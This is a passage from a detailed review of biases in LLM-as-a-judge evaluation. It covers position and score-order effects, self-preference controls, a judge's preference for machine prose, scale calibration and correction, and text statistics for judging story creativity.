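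A count as lopsided as 794 to 1 could also come from the program that reads the replies, for example if it recorded every unreadable reply as B. There is no evidence that this happened here, but it is easy to check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends reporting what share of replies the program could read and what it did with the rest.

### The order of the scores in a rubric

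Position bias also affects pointwise scoring, where the judge sees only one text. A rubric often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and the judge chooses one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of that list matters. They had six open models score each text with the five scores listed in ten different orders, such as 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and 5-4-3-2-1, so that each score appeared in each position equally often. A judge whose choice depended only on the text would choose each position 20% of the time.

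When judging news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the summary shown last 31% of the time and the one shown first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last about equally often. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

Depending on the judge and the dataset, the order of the scores changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several orders reduces this effect, and random orders work about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders tripled the cost of judging and gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave. For judges with little bias, such as GPT-OSS-120B, averaging barely improved agreement with human ratings.

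### What the remedies cost

In pairwise comparison, choosing at random which text comes first stops position bias from consistently helping one system. This takes no extra calls, but it leaves each single verdict as unreliable as before. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the order changed, but all eight of its judges changed some, so random order is worthwhile even with a strong judge.

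Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and leaves a pair without a winner if the judge's choice changes with the order. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same summary in both orders for only 47% of the pairs. Soumik found that order-swapping lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three judges on deliberately misleading pairs. One likely reason is that a reversal becomes a tie, which counts as a mistake when one of the answers is right.

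Allowing ties takes no extra calls, but in Zarei and colleagues' study, adding a tie option to the ordinary prompt raised disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a pair as a disagreement if the judge chose the same slot twice or called a tie in only one order. With the tie option and the article above, GPT-5-mini chose the same slot twice in 13% of pairs, down from 27%. But it called a tie in only one order in another 26%, so its total disagreement rose to 39%.

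Mentioning ties changed DeepSeek-V3.1's choices between A and B, even though it almost never used the tie option. With the article above the summaries, its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%.

The researchers got better results by combining three changes:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary separately, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner.
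2. It then compares the two summaries on each of these criteria, with the notes in front of it.
3. It can call a tie on any criterion.

Zarei and colleagues report that adding both the notes and the tie option to judging by criterion cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Without either, judging by criterion was usually worse than asking for one overall choice. The last column shows how often the full method picked the same winner in both orders.

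| Judge and place of article | Disagreement: one overall choice | Disagreement: by criterion, no notes or ties | Disagreement: by criterion with notes and ties | Same winner twice: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, above | 53% | 40% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, below | 33% | 38% | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, above | 28% | 74% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, below | 46% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
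| GPT-5-mini, above | 27% | 40% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini, below | 49% | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, above | 25% | 33% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, below | 24% | 34% | 12% | 24% |

Compared with one overall choice, the full method still reduced disagreement in seven of the eight cases, by 21% to 66%. In the eighth case, GPT-4o-mini with the article above, disagreement rose from 28% to 36%. These comparisons are rough because the full method gives four verdicts per pair instead of one.

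The notes add one call per summary, or 800 on top of the 2,400 comparisons, and make every comparison prompt longer. The larger drawback is that fewer comparisons produce a winner. The judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of the comparisons, mostly on coherence and fluency. Those ties may well be right, since modern models nearly always write fluent summaries. On informativeness, where the summaries were more likely to differ, the median disagreement was still 43%, against 4% on fluency. So the overall figures greatly overstate how much this method helps a developer find out which summary covers the article better.

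Length budgets change the texts and don't change the judge. Zarei and colleagues needed about 2,750 drafts to get 800 summaries, or 3.4 drafts each, and four summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts. The budget also changes what the comparison measures. GLM-4.5-Air tends to write very short summaries, which its users would notice, but repeated rewriting removes this tendency before the judge compares the summaries. Rewriting can also add or remove facts. Developers can't use length budgets on texts that must be judged as written, such as students' essays.

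These results don't show that the verdicts became more accurate. A judge that always chose the longer summary would never change its verdict when the order changed, and neither would one that always called a tie. Zarei and colleagues also checked whether the consistent choices were coherent, using sets of three summaries for which a judge had a consistent winner in every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, whereas random choices would produce one in 25%. But a judge that chose only by length would also avoid circles. When the researchers allowed ties and combined the verdicts from both orders, kappa between any two of the four judges was only 0.29 to 0.52, so many of the verdicts must be wrong, whichever judge is closest to what readers would say.

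## Models judging their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own text over an equally good text by another author. It matters most when a developer uses a model to judge its own output against that of rival models.

The best-known evidence comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which also include a human-written summary of every article. Each model then had to compare its own summary with one by another model or a person, choosing the better summary in one test and identifying its own in another. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to its own summary.

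All three models favored their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model became at recognition, the more it preferred its own text. In another test, they labeled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On the XSum dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled with their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made no clear difference, and it had no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset.

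Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that models favor their own text because they recognize it. The label test shows only that a judge responds to a name, and most evaluations hide the names. In the training test, models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers take this as a sign that training didn't distort the result, but it also suggests that something other than recognition can change both scores. One candidate is confidence, because the scores are probabilities and training made them more extreme. A model could score higher on both questions just by assigning higher probabilities to choices it already made.

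### When a judge is right to prefer its own text

The 2024 experiments had no independent measure of which summary was better. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, it should prefer its own. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an indirect check. If two models agree about the quality of a pair of summaries, one written by each, the probabilities they give to their own summaries should add up to 1. The sums were above 1, which the researchers take to mean that both models sometimes preferred their own.

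But the sum can exceed 1 without bias. Suppose GPT-4's summary is better and GPT-4 gives it a probability of 90%, while Llama 2 can't tell the two apart and gives its own summary 50%. The sum is 1.4, and neither model has favored itself. Llama 2 may well have been guessing, since it changed 89% of its answers when the two summaries switched order.

A model may choose its own text because that text is better, or because the item is too hard for it to judge. The second case is common on questions with a right answer. A model that got a math problem wrong often can't recognize that another model got it right, and if it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time.

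### Swapping in another model's losing text

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran the tests of four earlier studies, including the news summaries, in a way that separates these cases. Their formulas use two averages over a set of tasks. SP is the average probability that the judge votes for its own text over a rival's. Acc is the share of tasks on which its text really is better, according to an answer key or to other LLMs acting as neutral judges. Bias is the difference:

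Bias = SP − Acc

This can be split into the tasks that the judge's text should lose and those it should win:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own text when that text is worse. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same probability when its text is better.

The bias score can mislead on its own. A judge that picks between two texts at random has an SP of 0.5, so its bias is +30 points if its own text deserves to win 20% of the time and −30 points if it deserves to win 80% of the time. Such a judge appears to favor its own text if it writes poorly and to disfavor it if it writes well, even though authorship has no effect on its choices.

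The remedy is a control. For each task that the judge's text lost, the researchers found a text by a third model that had lost to the same rival. They then had the judge compare that text with the rival's:

Surplus = (probability of voting for its own losing text) − (probability of voting for the third model's losing text)

If the judge is only guessing, it will guess in both comparisons and the average surplus will be near zero.

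Suppose a judge's summaries are better than another model's for 60 of 100 articles and worse for 40. The judge picks its own summary with probability 0.85 when that summary is better and 0.45 when it is worse.

SP = 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.69

Bias = 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09

Unearned credit = 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18

Unrecognized merit = 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09

If its 40 losing summaries were replaced with a third model's losing summaries, and the judge voted for those with a probability of 0.40, the surplus would be 0.05. The judge would have given 16 of the 18 points of unearned credit to another model's poor summaries too, so only 2 depend on who wrote them.

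### How much self-preference survives

These are some of the results. The third column is the second minus the surplus.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing text | Votes for another model's losing text | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
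| Qwen2.5 32B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German–English translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | +3.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The surplus was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task.

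The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. The abstract reads as if the results that stayed significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference. In the introduction, judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it, which would leave about a tenth. The results support the introduction. Dividing each surplus by the original rate of votes for losing texts gives the share of self-preference that remains. For the 50 results outside news summaries, the average reduction is 89.6%. With the news summaries included, it would be 93.5%.

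The original rate counts every vote for the judge's own losing text as self-preference, even if the vote was a guess. The surplus in percentage points is easier to interpret. Over the same 50 results, judges voted for their own losing text 38.8% of the time on average, and the surplus averaged 4.8 points. This average surplus is small, but the error could be five times as large when Llama 3.3 70B judges its own answers.

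This control removes anything that affects the judge's ratings of its own text and the third model's text equally. That includes guessing, but it would also include a general preference for LLM writing, so "uncertainty" is too narrow a name for what the control removes.

The negative results for news summaries don't prove that GPT-4 is biased against itself. The control matches texts only on having lost to the same rival, and they may have lost by different margins. The texts that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better, in which case the control could hide some self-preference. Still, the 2024 claim rests on summaries of this kind, and they don't support it once the control is applied.

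### Larger judges

The control reverses an earlier finding that larger models favor themselves less. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that finding, measuring bias as SP minus Acc and using the majority verdict of three other LLMs to decide which text was better. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5B) and 2.1 points for the 14B model.

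The smallest model votes for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and for another model's 50.0% of the time, so it is almost certainly guessing. Guessing produces a bias of about 42 points if the model's answers should win 8% of the time, which is plausible for such a small model against a 70B one. The 14B model votes for its own losing answers 9.2 points more often than for another model's, and the 32B model 11.9 points more often. On multiple-choice questions, this gap rises steadily from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes depends on who wrote the text.

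For open-ended tasks, all of this relies on LLMs to judge which text is better. Chen and colleagues compared their three-model panel with people on 100 pairs. The two gave almost the same overall win rate (66% and 63%) but agreed on only 74 of the pairs (a kappa of about 0.43). The results on multiple-choice, math and coding questions are more trustworthy because those questions have answer keys.

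### What could cause the rest

Recognition is one explanation for the remaining surplus. Another is that the judge favors texts that give the answer it would choose. A model that wrongly picks B on a multiple-choice question will vote for any text that gives B, which its own text does but another model's wrong text may not. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement texts with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Averaged over three tests with answer keys, the surplus stayed at about 12 points for Qwen2.5 32B, rose from 4 to 13 for Llama 3.3 70B, and fell from 13 to 8 for Qwen2.5 72B. This preference may therefore explain part of the surplus for some judges, but it can't explain all of it.

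A third possibility is that judges favor familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text made of words it rates as likely has low perplexity for that model, as its own text usually does. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges give low-perplexity text higher scores than people do, whoever wrote it. On this account, a judge doesn't need to recognize its own text to favor it, and would give the same advantage to any equally predictable text.

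Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also makes it favor predictable prose. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of this training. Each version wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr.

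When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps. This is evidence against a strong effect of training on taste. It is weaker evidence about self-preference, because no judge read stories from its own model family, and OLMo-2 already slightly preferred predictable stories before the training.

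A preference for predictable text may also be correct. When Nik Khah and Bahreini made a Zephyr model write less predictable stories, some of the stories stopped making sense. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six.

Style is a fourth possible explanation. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting an answer also makes it harder to recognize and changes how predictable it is, so the result fits style, recognition and predictability equally well. Guessing could also produce it. If rewriting made the two models' answers more equal in quality, the weaker model would deserve more wins, and a guessing judge's bias would shrink with no change in its behavior.

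Asking the judge to reason before voting doesn't reliably fix any of this. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, reasoning cut Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on multiple-choice questions from 23.3 to 9.7 points but raised Qwen2.5 7B's on math problems from 9.4 to 18.9. These comparisons are rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more questions.

### A liking for machine prose

An LLM judge that prefers its own summary to a journalist's may favor its own writing or LLM writing in general. Comparing its text only with human text can't distinguish between the two.

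Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four LLMs judge 8,000 pairs of dictionary definitions without seeing the sources. The definitions came from five established English dictionaries and from the same four LLMs. They report self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points, far more than any surplus that Roytburg and colleagues found. But not all of that preference is bias if the model's definitions are better, and checking whether they are requires an independent judgment of the definitions. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.357, in a version for more than two raters), which suggests that they didn't simply share one taste.

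Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, provide the missing human judgments, but for a different kind of text, literature reviews. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and gave them pairs of reviews on topics they knew, without revealing who or what had written each one. Some reviews were by people and the rest by nine AI systems. The experts ranked the human reviews first for overall usefulness. When an AI review was compared with a human one and there was a clear winner, the AI review won 208 of 904 times (23%).

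The researchers then gave 500 of the pairs to Qwen3-235B, one of the nine systems, as the judge.

| Author of the review | Experts' rank | Qwen3-235B's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B (the judge) | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
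| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

The judge's own reviews rose two places, one because the human reviews fell seven places and the other by overtaking OpenAI Deep Research. Self-preference is therefore at most a small part of this judge's error, and most of the error comes from not crediting what experts valued in the human reviews. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistakes fluent, model-like prose for quality. It may also miss problems that take expertise to notice, such as suggestions for future research that are too generic to use.

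### Using a judge from another family

The usual advice is to use a judge from a different model family than the writer. The judge then never scores its own text, which removes self-preference in the strict sense, but a related bias may remain. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which judges also favored models related to them by training data or descent. Even a judge from another company may have been trained on the writer's output.

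A judge can favor machine prose just as strongly when it wrote none of the text itself. Zhao and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no reviews of its own in the contest, judge the pairs. On overall usefulness, it agreed with Qwen3-235B on 75% of the verdicts, while Qwen3-235B scored only 61% against the experts (with half a point whenever an expert saw no winner). The two judges seem to share many errors, though they come from different companies. However, the 75% covers all the pairs, so it doesn't show directly how DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the human reviews.

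Some other judges did much better. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ten authors to rank, a judge can't reach 0.77 if it puts the experts' first choice below sixth place. So GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably judged the human reviews less harshly, even though each had a closely related model among the writers. Choosing a more capable judge may therefore help more than choosing one unrelated to the writers.

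When both texts come from LLMs, a judge's general preference for machine prose helps both and largely cancels out, so a judge from a third model family is a reasonable choice. The preference doesn't cancel out when a developer compares a model with human writers, or a model's draft with an editor's revision of it. Developers can test a judge for this bias on pairs that people have already judged. In the 904 matches between human and AI reviews, for example, a judge that shared the experts' preferences would pick the AI review about 23% of the time.

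## Two hundred short stories scored by readers, a model and text statistics

An LLM judge can rank texts sensibly and still use a scale that means something different to readers. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected three kinds of score for 200 short stories: ratings by readers, ratings by an LLM judge, and seven statistics computed from the text.

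People wrote 100 of the stories for Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users post story ideas for others to write up. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote 20 each, from a different set of the forum's prompts. The readers were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people outside universities. They rated stories from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on overall creativity and ten related dimensions, without knowing who or what had written them. They gave 441 sets of ratings, an average of 2.21 per story. Tutone and colleagues report no figure for how much readers of the same story agreed.

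The readers could read each story in English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. The models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. Many readers therefore probably read the human stories in machine translation, which may have hidden some of the differences between human and machine prose.

The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It scored each dimension in a separate call, so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence the mark for originality, and it did the whole job three times. These are some of the average scores:

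| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

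On six of the 11 dimensions, including creativity, the judge gave every AI story a 5. Readers also rated the AI stories slightly higher on ten dimensions, but the difference was significant only for elaboration and authenticity.

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge has a strong self-preference. The judge wrote none of the stories, so at most it favors machine prose in general. It gave the AI stories a larger lead than readers did on nine dimensions, which supports such a bias. On creativity, though, the lead was 0.10 points with the judge and 0.11 with readers. The judge's creativity scores for the AI stories were already near the maximum, which could hide a bias. Its usefulness scores are doubtful because usefulness meant how well a story answered its prompt, and the judge saw only the story.

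### Shifted scales and stuck scales

A judge's scale is calibrated if the texts it gives a 4 also get about a 4 from people on average. Suppose readers and two judges score four stories:

| Story | Readers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| X | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Y | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Z | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Judge 1 scores every story one point higher than the readers do, but it puts all six pairs in the readers' order, so its Kendall's tau is 1. Subtracting a point from each score would make it match the readers exactly. Judge 2 gives all four stories a 5, the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. Its scores don't put any pair in order, and no formula can fix them, because it would change all four scores in the same way.

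Llama 3.3 70B has both problems. Subtracting 1.74 from its creativity scores would give averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.26 for the AI stories, almost exactly the readers' figures. But every AI story would still have the same score, so the scores couldn't be used to find the best AI story or the best of the five models. The human stories are only a little easier to rank. Their average before the subtraction was 4.90, the same as if ten stories had a 4 and ninety had a 5. In that case, only 900 of the 4,950 pairs would have different scores. For the human stories, the judge's tau with readers was 0.23 on creativity, 0.31 on elaboration and 0.01 on surprise.

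LLM judges scoring student essays had scales that were shifted but not stuck. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, so anyone choosing a judge by correlation alone would miss a large difference. Updating a judge can also shift its scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, which a school could mistake for a decline in its students' writing.

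Llama 3.3 70B was again the only judge more generous than people, but it scored English essays more harshly than people did, so its generosity depends on the task and the prompt. In the story study, a 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality in Llama's prompt, but excellent on the readers' scale. An ordinary story can contain clear evidence of creativity without being excellent, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Other judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where models scored solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10, two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the range.

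### Calibrated confidence

Calibration can also refer to a judge's confidence, which is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Judge 1 could score every story a point too high and still have perfectly calibrated confidence about which of two stories readers prefer.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured a judge's error as the squared difference between its probability that people prefer a text and the outcome, which is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. Suppose 70% of people prefer story X to story Y. A judge that gives X a probability of 100% has an average squared error of 0.30. One that gives X 70% has an error of 0.21, the lowest possible. Both pick X, so they have the same accuracy.

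### Information that the printed score leaves out

Before an LLM prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. A probability-weighted score uses all of them:

Score = Σ s × P(s)

Here s is a score on the scale and P(s) is the probability the judge assigns to it. Suppose a judge gives one story a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another story 55% and 45%. It would normally print a 5 for both, but their weighted scores are 4.90 and 4.55.

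Wang and colleagues compared this weighted score with the most likely score on pairs of answers with a known human preference. The weighted score did better in 92 of 120 tests. When GPT-4o scored the RewardBench answers one at a time without first writing an explanation, weighting raised its accuracy from 84% to 88%, with a tie counted as half right. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the weighted scores picked the preferred answer in 72% of those.

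Weighted scores might therefore separate some of the AI stories that Llama 3.3 70B gave a 5, but Tutone and colleagues used only the printed scores. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. It also tends to work less well if the judge reasons first, because nearly all the probability is then usually on one score. Llama 3.1 8B's weighted scores were 79% accurate on RewardBench without reasoning and 73% with it.

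The model may also contain information about quality that doesn't reach these probabilities. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested this with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open models with about 27 billion parameters each:

1. The models scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
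2. The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers inside the network, just before each score.
3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features of which only a few are active at a time, and kept the 42 to 87 features per criterion that were linked to high or low expert ratings.
4. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the experts' ratings from these features. They fitted it on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

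The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, though the gains on relevance were within the margin of error. The largest gains were on fluency, where Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen 3.5.

Most of the gain on fluency comes from correcting the scale. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 matched it for only 13% and usually gave a lower score. The judges' prompt included an instruction to penalize capitalization errors, and the summaries were all in lowercase, which may explain the low scores. Gemma 3 still ranked the summaries somewhat like the experts, with a tau of 0.25 before rounding.

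The probe learned the experts' scale from 1,280 ratings that the judge never saw. For a fairer comparison, Haldar and colleagues also fitted a formula to the probabilities that the judge gave to the five scores. This raised Gemma 3's alpha from −0.42 to 0.38, closing about four fifths of the gap to the probe's 0.56. The remaining gap of 0.18 is the evidence that the model encodes more about fluency than its output contains, but it doesn't show that the judge uses this information when scoring. Using the information would also require a model with open weights and a large set of expert ratings.

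### Correcting the scale

A cheaper correction is to have people score a few of the texts and subtract the judge's average error from its scores. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays per judge, and the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. With only ten essays, it fell to 167. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, a harsh judge from Amazon, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark because the correction shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the order of the essays unchanged.

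Subtracting one number also assumes that the judge is equally harsh on good and bad texts. On two of four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on the better ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) instead adapts a method from exam scoring that matches ranks. For example, a score higher than 30% of the judge's scores becomes the human score that is higher than 30% of human scores. This can stretch one part of the scale more than another, but it needs more data than subtraction does. When Sunkavalli matched ranks using 100 essays, the typical error was 178 points, larger than with subtraction.

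Another approach is to anchor the scale by describing each score or showing examples. The judge in the story study had a description of every score and still gave mostly 5s. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave judges examples of marked physics essays. This brought the judges' average mark close to the human average, but their rankings still had almost no correlation with the human ones. The researchers illustrate how this can happen with a marker who gives five essays the right set of marks (12, 14, 16, 18 and 20) in reverse order, so that the average and spread are perfect but the rank correlation is −1.

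Changing the range of scores a judge can give has unpredictable effects. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same texts on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. On a writing benchmark, an average of 21% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–5 scale, compared with 7% on a set of math problems. Some of these differences would probably also appear if the judge used the same scale twice. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends 0–5 as the closest match to human scores, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range varied by judge and dataset. A finer scale doesn't necessarily produce fewer ties. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 99 possible scores instead of nine, the share of tied pairs rose from 17% to 20%.

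### Statistics that need no judge

Text statistics give the same result every time and need neither a reader nor an LLM judge. Tutone and colleagues compared their statistics with the readers' ratings using Spearman's rho, and most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case Llama 3 8B:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ))

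N is the number of tokens, and P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers sometimes use high perplexity as a sign of surprising writing, but clumsy or incoherent writing raises it too. Readers gave slightly lower ratings to the less predictable stories, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

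Distinct n-grams measure repetition by dividing the number of different words, or runs of n words, by the total number. Longer texts repeat more words, so Tutone and colleagues used a version that divides the number of different words by the number expected in a random text of the same length:

Expected number = V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 400-word story is expected to contain 397 distinct words. The adjustment therefore has almost no effect on a story this short, and longer stories will still tend to get lower scores. The correlations with readers' ratings of surprise, originality and value were slightly negative but not significant.

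Sentence-embedding diversity represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and subtracts the average similarity between sentences from 1. If three sentences have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the diversity is 0.6. A high value can come from a story with many ideas or from an incoherent one. The measure correlated negatively with readers' creativity ratings.

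The Creativity Index measures how little of a text already appears on the web. For each length L from 5 to 12 words, it calculates the share of the text's words that are not in any run of L or more words found on the web, then adds up the eight shares. Suppose the longest match in "Once upon a time there was a lighthouse that wept" is the first seven words. For lengths 5, 6 and 7, only the last three of the ten words are new, so each share is 0.3. For the other five lengths, all ten words are new, so each share is 1. The index is 3 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 = 5.9 out of 8, while ten random words would probably score 8.

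The index correlated only weakly with readers' ratings of creativity (0.07), and no more than 0.11 with any other rating. The human stories came from a public website, so the web collection used for matching may contain some of them, which would make original stories look copied.

Syntactic templates are repeated patterns of parts of speech. "The old dog chased a small cat" and "A tall man opened the red door" share only the words "the" and "a", but they have the same pattern of articles, adjectives, nouns and verbs. Two of the statistics measure how much of a story consists of common patterns. A third measures how much the sequence of parts of speech shrinks when it is compressed like a computer file, since repetitive sequences shrink more. The third statistic had the strongest positive correlation with any reader rating, 0.29 with elaboration. Length may explain this, because longer texts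 usually compress better and have more room for detail.

### Whether noisy ratings explain the low correlations

With about two readers per story, even a perfect measure of creativity would not match the ratings closely. The usual correction for this is approximately:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √R

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

R is the reliability of the average rating, k is the number of readers per story, and r is the correlation between two single readers. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports an r of 0.37 for a speaking test for language learners. If r were only 0.2 for the story readers, R would be about 0.36, and a perfect measure would correlate at 0.60 with their average rating.

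The Creativity Index's 0.07 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.12. With 200 stories, the margin of error on the 0.07 is about ±0.14, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.35. Noise could therefore hide a modest relationship, but it could hide a strong one, such as 0.7, only if r were about 0.04, meaning that readers hardly agreed at all. The correlations for elaboration suggest that the ratings on that dimension, at least, were not pure noise.

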